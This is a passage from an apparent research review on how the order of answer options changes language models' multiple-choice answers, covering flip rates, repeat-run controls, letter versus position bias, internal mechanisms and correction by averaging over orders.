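An accurate model is stable partly because its accuracy limits how often it can flip. With four options, a model that is 90% accurate can flip on at most 40% of questions, while one that is 75% accurate could flip on all of them.

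The flip rate in turn limits how far accuracy can move. A stable question is right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation, so a model's accuracies in any two rotations differ by at most F. But a small difference in accuracy doesn't imply a low flip rate, because gains and losses cancel:

change in accuracy = (answers gained − answers lost) / N

share of answers changed = (gained + lost + moved between wrong options) / N

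Song and colleagues found that reordering the options changed many of Jev 1.14's answers but barely changed its accuracy. Jev 1.14 is a decision model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they reversed the options of 1,700 questions, 113 of its answers changed from correct to wrong, 120 from wrong to correct, and 176 from one wrong option to another. In total, 409 answers (24%) changed, while accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points (7/1,700). Across eight orders, its accuracy stayed within 1.53 percentage points, but it got 27.8% of the questions it had initially answered correctly wrong at least once.

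### Repeating the same order as a control

Some of these changes might have happened without any reordering. Many systems pick tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Even at temperature 0, which should always select the most probable token, a company's servers may return different answers to the same prompt. An evaluator therefore also needs to repeat the questions with the options in the same order and count how many answers change.

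Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, compare the two conditions by subtraction:

order excess = flip rate across K orders − flip rate across K repeats of one order

The reordered and same-order conditions need the same number of calls, because extra calls give a model more chances to change its answer. Ok and colleagues found that GPT-6-luna flipped on 34.2% of their MMLU questions over four rotations. When they compared two calls at a time, it changed 21.0% of its answers when the order differed and 16.8% when the order was the same. For GPT-6.1-sol, the corresponding figures were 1.6% and 1.7%, so reordering had no detectable effect beyond ordinary variation.

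The control can also change which model looks more sensitive to order. In the tests by Song and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash lost 48.0% of its initially correct answers over eight orders, far more than Jev 1.14. But it also lost 42.1% over eight repeats of the original order, so reordering added only 5.9 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for Jev 1.14.

The order excess is an estimate, and random variation can make it negative. It doesn't identify which flips the order caused. It can also understate order sensitivity in an erratic model, because a question whose answer already changes under repetition adds nothing to the excess, even if the order also affects the answer.

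Repeating identical prompts is a useful control even for an open model with a deterministic readout, because small numerical differences between runs on graphics processors can change answers. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about videos and always took the most probable token. Within a run, 2,952 duplicate prompts gave identical answers. But in a separate run with the same settings, the most frequent answer across ten option orders changed on 2.34% of questions for one model and 3.67% for another. Repeating prompts within a single run would not have revealed these changes.

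## How far option order changes model answers

Published estimates of the effect of option order range from less than one percentage point to more than 70. Models have become less sensitive to order since the first large experiments in 2023, but much of this range comes from how researchers chose the orders and what they measured.

### The experiments of 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions with three to five options. They used the answer key to look for the orders in which each model did best and worst. GPT-4 got 92.3% of a set of logic puzzles right in the original order, 97.3% in the best orders and 84.2% in the worst, a gap of 13.1 points. In abstract algebra, its scores ranged from 27% to 80%, a gap of 53 points. InstructGPT's gaps ranged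 from 43 to 74 points. Both models still had large gaps when the prompt included solved examples.

Because the order could differ from question to question, the best score is the share of questions the model got right in at least one order, and the worst is the share it got right in every order. The gap between them is the share it got right in some orders and wrong in others. Guessing widens this gap. A model that guessed at random in each of the 24 orders of a four-option question would be right at least once 99.9% of the time and right in all 24 almost never, so its gap would be close to 100 points. InstructGPT's 74-point gap on the logic puzzles shows that it rarely gave the same answer in every order. A benchmark score could move that far only if someone picked the order of the options for each question to raise or lower the score.

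A milder test puts the correct answer to every question at the same letter. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on MMLU without solved examples in the prompt. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

| Model | Original order | Keys at A | Keys at B | Keys at C | Keys at D | Average of the four | Placement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 53.4% | 27.0 |
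| Vicuna 33B | 57.0% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% | 57.2% | 21.0 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% | 51.1% | 19.6 |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 50.5% | 30.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 64.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 13.3 |

When every correct answer was moved to A, LLaMA 30B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had led by 14 points in the original order. The letter that raised scores differed between models, even between Falcon 40B and its instruction-tuned version. Models scored higher when the correct answers were at the letters they tended to choose. On 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, LLaMA 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

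For every model in the table, the average score over the four placements is within about a point of the original score. MMLU spreads its correct answers over the four letters, so favourable and unfavourable placements largely cancel. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for questions about teaching. Some models chose D too rarely, but their ordinary scores were very close to their averages over the four placements.

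A model's bias toward certain letters can change its score on a benchmark whose correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters. If 40% of the correct answers were at A and 20% each at B, C and D, LLaMA 30B would score about 56.4%, three points more than with an even spread.

*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) tested two ways of reordering options on the same models. Choosing the worst order for every question pushed most scores below chance. Moving the correct answers had a much weaker effect, even on models with a clear position bias, so the order of the distractors must matter too.

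Even small shifts in accuracy can reorder a leaderboard when models have similar scores. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that minor changes to popular multiple-choice benchmarks, such as reordering the options or using another method to select the model's answer, moved models by up to eight places.

### Moving the key in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the key-moving test with eight newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They put the keys of about 14,000 MMLU questions at A, B, C and D in turn. The models did not use their thinking modes, but in half of the runs the prompt asked them to reason step by step. The table gives each model's placement range in percentage points.

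| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Chain-of-thought, no examples | Chain-of-thought, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
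| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to the position of the key. The smallest model is indeed much more sensitive than the rest, but the trend among the others is weak. Averaged over the four prompts, Qwen3-32B has a range of 3.8 points, smaller than Qwen3-235B (6.6) or DeepSeek-V4 (4.6). Most models did best when the key came first.

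The prompt often mattered more than the model's size. Without examples, chain-of-thought prompting cut the average range from 8.0 points to about 3.5, although it made no difference to GPT-5.2 and increased the range of DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding five solved examples to a direct-answer prompt increased the range of three models, most of all Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. The letters of the correct answers in the examples may bias the models' choices.

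Option order affected some models far more in languages other than English. The researchers used 1,425 translated questions per language and chain-of-thought prompts without examples. GPT-5.2 had a range of 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish, 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's range was only 2.6 points in Chinese but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's range was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. With this many questions, a range of two or three points could be partly chance, but a range of 20 points could not. The paper doesn't explain why particular models do so badly in particular languages, so a good result in English is weak evidence about any other language.

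The researchers also describe reasoning models as almost immune to position bias, but on multiple-choice questions they tested this only with the two DeepSeek models. Thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across the four letters. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even without thinking mode, which left little room for improvement.

### Shuffling the options

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested more reasoning models, but with a weaker test. Ku gave eight models 1,037 five-option questions from past LSATs, the American law school admission test, first in the original order and then in one shuffled order. No model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 98.0%.

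Results on individual questions changed more than total scores. Among the six larger models, the share of questions that switched between right and wrong ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 6.2% for QwQ-32B. For two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the shares were 25% and 30%. One of them lost 150 right answers and gained 158.

Ku reads this near-balance as evidence that the small models' answers varied at random rather than with position, but gains and losses would also balance in a model with a strong letter bias, because a random shuffle moves about as many correct answers towards a favoured letter as away from it. The distributions of letters the models chose are better evidence, since none differed significantly from an even spread. The small models were also inconsistent without shuffling. When Ku sampled five answers to each question, the 7-billion-parameter model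 gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of questions, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.

Song and colleagues used harder questions, more option orders and newer models, and repeated the original order as a control. They drew 1,200 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark and 500 from LEXam, a set of law exam questions with up to 32 options. Each model answered every question in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. The six generative models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, ran at low reasoning effort.

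The models' accuracies ranged from roughly 56% to 72%, and none varied by more than 2.59 points across the eight orders. But their individual answers changed a good deal. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed 56 answers from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong option to another. Of the questions it initially answered correctly, it got about 11% wrong at least once across the eight orders. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the figure was 35.9%.

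Most of this instability had little to do with option order. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost 32.3% of its initially correct answers when the original order was repeated eight times, so reordering added only 3.6 points. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer in all eight repeats on 82.0% of questions. Across the six generative models, the share of questions on which a model gave more than one answer was 2.1 to 7.2 points higher with eight different orders than with eight repeats.

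Models that choose an option without writing anything were much more sensitive to option order. For the two versions of Jev, the decision model described earlier, the corresponding increase was about 26 points. Song and colleagues also tested twelve open models built to imitate Jev, which lost at most 1.3% of their initially correct answers when the order stayed the same, but between 23.2% and 64.2% when it changed. A model that answers the same prompt consistently may therefore still be very sensitive to order.

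### What explains the different results

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. Putting every correct answer at the same letter reveals a model's systematic preference because the preference affects all the questions in the same direction. Random shuffling hides it by spreading the correct answers across the letters. LLaMA 30B's accuracy varied by 27 points depending on which letter held the correct answers, but it would still score about 53% on a shuffled MMLU. The stable accuracies in the experiments by Ku and by Song and colleagues therefore don't contradict the ranges found by Li and colleagues.

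Random variation also affects the measures differently. It largely cancels out in an average over 14,000 questions but builds up in a count of questions that fail at least once, which is why Song and colleagues needed repeated runs. They also kept each label attached to its option, so their results mainly concern the option's place in the list.

Whether a model reasons before answering also affects how much option order matters. Small models that answer directly often change their answers when the options are reordered. In *Bits or permutations*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) measured the probabilities that two Qwen3 models gave to each answer letter on 1,200 four-option questions, each shown in eight orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 55%. They always took the most probable letter, so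 random sampling can't account for these changes.

Reasoning often reduces a model's preference for certain letters without making its answers consistent. The small models in Ku's experiment wrote long reasoning and showed no significant letter preference, yet changed their answers on a quarter or more of the questions. Hanna and Feng found the same with Llama 3.1 8B. But reasoning doesn't always reduce this preference much. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason step by step, the standard deviation of its recall across letters fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU, and didn't fall at all on a set of school science questions.

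It's less clear that reasoning explains the contrast between the generative models and Jev, because those systems also differ in training, interface and how they turn a prompt into a choice. The comparison by Li and colleagues is better controlled, since they changed the prompt and kept the model the same.

Question difficulty has a large effect on how often models change their answers. The two versions of Jev changed their answers on 27.5% and 31.0% of the SuperGPQA questions labelled easy, and on more than 60% of those labelled hard. The generative models' answers were also more stable on easier questions. Song and colleagues separately examined 487 questions that both versions of Jev and all six generative models had initially answered correctly. GPT-6.1-sol later failed at least once on only 1.6% of these and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 3.9%, but GLM-5.3-Flash failed on 30.4%.

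High accuracy can also hide order sensitivity. In Ku's data, GPT-5 got 15 of the 1,037 questions wrong in at least one of the two orders, and it got 5 of those 15 (33%) right in the other order. DeepSeek-R1 did the same on 25 of 38 (66%), and the small 7-billion-parameter model on 308 of 599 (51%). The small model switched between right and wrong about 60 times as often as GPT-5 across all questions, but only about 1.5 times as often across the questions each model got wrong at least once. The larger models' apparent stability comes mostly from having so few wrong answers. Some of these switches would also have happened on a second run in the original order.

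In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 questions from five MMLU subjects with the answer options in every possible order, using 24,000 calls. A statistical test detected position bias only where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. In those cases, some weaker models became steadily less accurate as the correct answer moved from A to D, while others did worse only at D.

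When a model's accuracy is above 95%, it makes too few errors to distinguish an uneven spread across answer positions from chance. Tamba argues that finding no bias in this range means that bias can't be measured, not that the model is unbiased. He places every frontier model in this range on standard MMLU.

The accuracy at which a bias becomes undetectable also depends on the number of questions. Tamba's 24,000 calls cover about 250 questions per model, each in 24 orders. Li and colleagues used about 14,000 questions and could measure much smaller differences. A smaller test could easily miss the 3.6-point range they found for GPT-5.2 on English MMLU.

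A bias that can't be detected at 97% accuracy is harmless if the only goal is to compare MMLU scores. With four options, a model that averages 97% can't vary by more than 12 points depending on where the correct answer is placed, and the real variation is probably much smaller. But the same model may then face harder questions, where it is less sure of its answers and option order can affect more of them.

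The flip rate also rises when a model loses accuracy because its weights are stored with fewer bits, which people who run models on their own computers often do to save memory. When Khan and colleagues reduced the weights of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 4 bits, its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1%, and its pairwise flip rate rose from 42% to 64%. For the larger model, accuracy fell by 5.6 points and the flip rate rose from 28% to 34%. For both models, the researchers found no more flips than the loss of accuracy alone would predict, although they call this a weak test.

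The effect of the number of options is harder to assess. On LEXam, the two versions of Jev changed their answers on about 21% of four-option questions when the options were reordered, and on 68% and 74% of 32-option questions. GLM-5.3-Flash changed its answers on 97.6% of the 32-option questions. But the four-option and 32-option sets contain different questions, and all the models also scored lower with 32 options. Among questions with four to ten options, Jev's answers did not become steadily less stable as the number of options grew.

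Option order also changes answers when there are only a few options. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the two versions of Jev lost 16.4% and 22.1% of their initially correct answers over eight orders, compared with 4.1% and 7.1% over eight repeats. GPT-6.1-sol lost 3.3%. Song and colleagues did not add distractors to the same questions, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of list length.

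### Questions with no correct answer

Some evaluations ask a model to choose between courses of action and have no answer key. Without accuracy scores, evaluators have to look for a preference for one position in the model's choices.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios in which a model advises a state on nuclear policy. They varied the state and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. They shuffled the options on every run and recorded which action the model chose and where that action appeared in the list.

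In the escalation scenarios, which have five options, every position received between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers, close to the even share of 20%. The arms control scenarios have only two options, to cooperate or not. Seven of the eight models chose the second option more often than the first, and Llama 4 Maverick chose the second 65.3% of the time. A model would show the same imbalance if it picked the second option regardless of content on 31% of prompts and split its other answers evenly.

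Where the models clearly preferred one action, their answers couldn't favour the first or second option. In the proliferation scenarios, they advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99% of responses. Shuffling put that advice first about half the time, so their answers split almost exactly in half between the two positions. As with very accurate models on MMLU, this even split doesn't show that the models would ignore option order on questions where they had a weaker preference.

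Jensen and colleagues don't consider these imbalances a major cause for concern. That is mostly reasonable for their own results, because shuffling the options stops a preference for the second position from favouring either action. But answers that depend on position still split equally between the two actions, which pulls the reported shares towards 50%. The preference also makes individual answers less reliable. Llama gave the same advice in all five runs on only 49% of the arms control prompts, compared with 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one model that did not favour the second position. Nobody can tell from these runs how much of the disagreement came from the order, because the researchers also sampled the answers with some randomness and did not repeat any prompt in a fixed order.

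If the options always appeared in the same order, a model's preference for the first or second option would look like a view on policy. Suppose a model picks the second option regardless of content on 31% of prompts and chooses "cooperate" and "refuse" equally often on the rest. It would appear to favour cooperation about 65% of the time if "cooperate" always came second, but only about 35% if it always came first.

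## Why models favour certain letters and positions

No single cause explains why one model favours A and another C. Letter bias and position bias can both contribute, and each matters most when two options are almost tied. Studies of models' internal workings show how such a preference could influence the answer. The source of the preference is less clear, though training data probably plays a part.

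### Letter or place

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with shuffled letters and with no letters. In the ordinary format, the model's recall on MMLU had a standard deviation across the letters (RStd) of 5.5 points.

This model's bias was almost entirely towards particular letters rather than positions. Shuffling the letters spreads any preference for a position evenly over them, yet RStd fell only to 5.1. With the letters removed, only a preference for a position could make recall uneven, and RStd fell to 1.0. The pattern was the same on a set of school science questions, where RStd was 3.3 in the ordinary format, 3.7 with shuffled letters and 0.6 without letters.

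Other models gave less tidy results. The table shows what happened on MMLU when the researchers removed the letters.

| Model | RStd with letters | RStd without letters | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy without letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 | 67.2% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| LLaMA 30B | 8.5 | 7.0 | 53.1% | 49.3% |
| Falcon 40B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 51.8% | 44.2% |
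| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 50.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 64.0% | 58.9% |

Removing the letters lowered RStd by an average of 6.4 points across all 20 models, but raised it for the two Llama 2 models in the table. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter bias and position bias can partly cancel each other out. A model biased towards the letter D but against the last position would appear fairly unbiased until the letters were removed.

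For the open models, the researchers also had to change how they read the answers, comparing the probabilities of the options' texts instead of their letters, and accuracy usually fell. Some of the remaining unevenness may come from this method rather than from a preference for certain positions.

Later work found cases where an option's position matters more than the symbol labelling it. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed its answer when only the symbols changed and when only the order did. Order had the larger effect in 11 of the first 16 MMLU subjects alphabetically, from abstract algebra to elementary mathematics. In conceptual physics, for example, the model changed 80.0% of its answers when the order changed and 50.2% when the symbols did. The five exceptions were all in mathematics, physics or chemistry. But the model got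 fewer than 40% of the questions right in each of these subjects, so these results largely describe how it guesses.

The evidence from the decision model Jev is cleaner. When Song and colleagues reversed the list of options but kept each option's label the same, Jev changed many of its answers.

Position also matters in tasks where the model doesn't choose a letter. Li and colleagues gave eight models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions in the list. In English, a model's best and worst accuracy differed by 3.1 points on average, and by 6.8 points for the smallest model. With 500 questions per language, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

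Whether letter bias or position bias dominates depends on the model. Letter bias dominated in GPT-3.5 Turbo and position bias dominates in Jev, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Near ties

A model that favours the letter A doesn't always choose it, so the preference must change only some answers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that the order of the options decides the answer when a model is unsure which of its top two or three choices is right.

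An example with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose a model scores each option on its content, then adds 0.5 to whichever option is at A. In the seasons question, the content scores are 2.0 for the tilt, 1.7 for the distance and −1.0 for each of the other two options.

| Rotation | Option at A | Score of the tilt | Score of the distance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | distance | 2.0 | 2.2 | distance |
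| 1 | brightness | 2.0 | 1.7 | tilt |
| 2 | tilt | 2.5 | 1.7 | tilt |
| 3 | speed | 2.0 | 1.7 | tilt |

The model's answer flips because the bonus is larger than the 0.3 gap between the top two options. If the tilt option scored 3.0, the model would have the same bias, but its answer would never flip.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka couldn't see the probabilities of GPT-4 or InstructGPT, so their evidence was indirect. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst option orders was larger on tasks where the models made more errors. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, and many of these questions had two options with similar meanings. One asked what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and offered both "overpriced" and "expensive".

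When asked whether more than one choice could be a highly probable answer, the models also answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. That figure means little without the same figure for stable questions, since a model might answer yes to almost anything.

Their best evidence came from moving the model's top two options. On commonsense questions, placing these at opposite ends of the list reproduced 62.9% of the gap between GPT-4's scores on the best and worst orders. When they fixed the two side by side and reordered the rest, only 22.7% of the gap remained. Most of the effect therefore came from the model choosing between its two leading options. Zheng and colleagues object that the study never separated the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, so what it calls "positional bias" could come from either.

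Ok and colleagues measured the near-ties directly in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they took the gap in probability between the two most probable letters in the original order, then tested how well this gap separated questions that flipped from questions that didn't. The median AUC was 0.85. In a typical combination of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

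Hard questions might produce both small gaps and flips, so the researchers checked whether the gap predicted flips only because it tracked accuracy. The AUC was still 0.76 among questions that a model got wrong in every order. It was 0.70 when they compared questions on which the model's answer flipped with all those on which it kept to one wrong answer.

They also used 5% of the questions to estimate how much each model preferred each letter, then compared these preferences with the letters it chose on the flipping questions in the other 95%. On four-option benchmarks, the two patterns had a median cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When they reassigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, the similarity fell to −0.10.

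These correlations fit the conjecture but don't establish the cause. The gap is calculated from the model's final probabilities, which already include any preference for a letter. Almost any disturbance will also overturn a narrow lead, so a small gap shows which questions are vulnerable but not what changes their answers. The cosine compares two measurements of the same bias on different questions, so it shows that the bias is consistent but not where it comes from. It also can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of position, since A always came first.

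Changing a model's letter preference is a better test of whether it causes flips than measuring a correlation. In the invented example, removing the bonus for A would stop the flip. When Ok and colleagues divided each model's estimated letter preference out of its probabilities, the positional skew fell by about 36% on average, but the flip rate fell by only about 2%. The estimated fixed bonus for each letter therefore can't account for most flips. The preference may vary from question to question, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka supposed, or the estimate may be too rough, and the experiment doesn't show which.

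### How a model connects an option to its letter

To answer "C", a model has to recognise that the tilt causes the seasons and find the letter that goes with the tilt, a skill that Robinson and Wingate call symbol binding. Two studies have traced this process inside models.

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's information separately. An attention head forms a query at the current token, compares it with a key (unrelated to a question's answer key) at every earlier token, and copies information from the tokens that match best.

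Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Applied to the seasons question with the tilt at C, their account runs as follows:

1. The model works out that the tilt is the right content. The study didn't investigate this step.
2. At the last token of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads attend to the words of the right option and bring information about it to that token.
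3. "Correct letter" heads use this information to form a query that roughly means "the third item in the list". It matches the label C.
4. These heads copy the identity of that label to the output, which raises the score of "C".
5. Other heads near the end of the network probably amplify the result.

To test this, the researchers identified 45 attention heads and feed-forward networks with a large direct effect on the output, and replaced their activity with activity from a prompt whose correct answer had a different letter. The model then mostly answered with the correct letter for that other prompt.

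The query in step 3 appears to combine an option's position with its label, such as "third in the list" with "labelled C". When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, their simplified version of the "third item" signal recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. Letter bias and position bias may therefore not be fully separate inside the model.

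Chinchilla also has components that could produce a bias. Some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right, and most of the 13 feed-forward networks among the 45 components strongly support only one or two letters. If their contributions don't balance, some letters start with an advantage. Lieberum and colleagues didn't test whether this happens, but Li and Gao found direct evidence in GPT-2, a much smaller model that favours A. Changing one vector in its feed-forward networks substantially reduced that preference (cited in Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024, *Answer, Assemble, Ace*).

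Wiegreffe and colleagues traced symbol binding in three newer models. They ran the same question with the correct answer at two different letters, and copied the internal state at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for most of this effect. Later layers raised the probability of the chosen letter.

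Two of the models showed traces of a preference that later layers overrode. Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured A at layer 20, whichever letter was correct, but this preference had mostly disappeared by layer 22. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only at layer 29.

A weak signal from the content might not override such a preference, which would connect these findings to the near-ties. Wiegreffe and colleagues did find that on harder benchmarks the letters' scores were close even when the model was right. But they traced only correct answers, and Lieberum and colleagues used six subjects in which Chinchilla did well. Both studies therefore explain how binding works when it succeeds, so the link to wrong answers remains a guess.

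A model that hasn't learned to bind letters to options chooses mostly by its preferences. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this skill with questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model could write "yellow", but an early version of Olmo 7B chose the letter almost at random. The model's accuracy at choosing the letter rose to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% on MMLU when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when researchers compared the options' texts instead. Failure to bind probably helps explain why very small models have such large letter preferences.

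*One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' responses. It identified and removed the part of their internal activity that varies with the position of the selected answer. For a model based on DeBERTa, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions on MMLU from 15.0 to 7.7 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation was only 0.8 points to begin with and didn't fall. The bias in some reward models therefore depends on a signal that can be identified, but that signal could represent either the letter or the position, because each position kept its usual letter.

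### Attention that only looks back

Most current language models use causal attention, which means that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When such a model reads the seasons question, it processes the option at A without information from the other three, while the option at D can draw on all of them. Reordering the options changes what the model computes for each one, so it may also change the answer.

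In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested how much order matters for larger parts of a prompt by giving 21 models reading-comprehension questions with the passage before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. The lower score was close to the score with no passage. When the passage comes last, the model has already processed the options without it.

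Forgetting the options doesn't explain the gap, because the models could still recall them when the passage came last. Unfamiliarity with the layout wasn't the main cause either, since solved examples in that layout raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. In models such as BERT, whose tokens can draw on text in both directions, the gap was 0.02 points.

BERT differs from newer models in many other ways, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the comparison with BERT. With the passage last, repeating the options after it so that they could attend to it raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. With the passage first, blocking the options from attending to it cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. This is well below the 54.5% scored with the passage last, so the block probably lowered accuracy in some other way too.

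Ok and Lee reordered the parts of the prompt, not the individual options. Their results make causal attention a plausible reason why option order can matter. But it doesn't explain why a model would favour A over D or the reverse, because models with the same kind of attention have opposite preferences.

### What training data can explain

Models may favour some letters because they are more common in training text. "A" is also an English word, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* mentions its frequency as a possible cause of letter bias. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest the same for Qwen's early bias towards A. But frequency can't fully explain letter bias, because GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C and B. Its bias also persisted with other symbols, with an RStd of 6.8 for lower-case letters and 3.8 for numbers.

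The correct answers to exam questions in the training data might also fall on some letters more often than others. A model trained to predict the next token would then learn which letter usually follows "Answer:". Zheng and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which had been trained on the same data. They found no consistent preference across sizes within the LLaMA or Llama 2 families. They suspect that the preference depends on how the data interacts with training order, model size and other settings.

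A model's preference tends to stay the same across subjects. LLaMA 30B, for example, favoured A and B on several benchmarks. But solved examples in the prompt can change the preference. The same model chose C too rarely without examples and too often with five.

People also favour certain positions. In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found that people who write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle of the list, and that people who guess tend to look for it there. A model could pick up this habit from human exams.

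Models also place correct answers unevenly when they write questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions on school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models write questions about images. Gemini models put the correct answer at B or C most often, much as people do. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, while Llama models favoured A in two of the three tasks. Almost all the models used D too rarely. Llama's preference for A suggests that human exams are not the only source of this bias.

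When Tang and colleagues had the models write questions without letters, the correct answers shifted further towards the first position. Zheng and colleagues saw the opposite effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo when they removed the letters. In Tang and colleagues' question-writing task, the letters seem to reduce a position bias rather than cause the uneven placement of answers.

The preference starts to take effect before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity while the models wrote the question, and it predicted the key's later position better than chance. They then altered this activity in Llama 3.2 3B on 200 questions whose key had been at A. With the most effective setting, the key moved to B in just over 22% of them, so the activity has some influence on the position but doesn't determine it.

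Models from the same family put the correct answer in similar places when they wrote questions, whereas Zheng and colleagues found no such similarity in the options models favoured when answering questions. The two studies used different generations of models, and nobody has yet compared how the same models write and answer questions, so it isn't known whether a model that tends to put the correct answer at B also tends to choose B when unsure.

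## Correcting for option order

An evaluator can reduce the effect of option order without knowing its cause. The simplest step is to shuffle the options of every question once, so that each letter holds about the same number of correct answers. This needs no extra runs, and it stops a model from gaining points because the letter it picks most often is correct too often. But each question still appears in only one order, so a model that picks A whenever it is unsure gets those questions right only when the shuffle puts the correct answer at A.

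Asking the model to disregard the order doesn't work well. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them without bias. On MMLU, the spread of its recall across the option letters (RStd) rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

### Averaging over orders

A more thorough remedy is to run each question in several orders. In each order, the evaluator looks up the probability of the letter that holds a given option, and then averages these probabilities:

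P_avg(o | q) = (1/m) × Σ P(letter of option o | q, order s)

The sum runs over the m orders tried, and the answer is the option with the highest average. Over all k! orders, every option benefits equally from any preference for a letter or a place. That takes 24 runs for a four-option question, while using only the k rotations gives the same balance in four.

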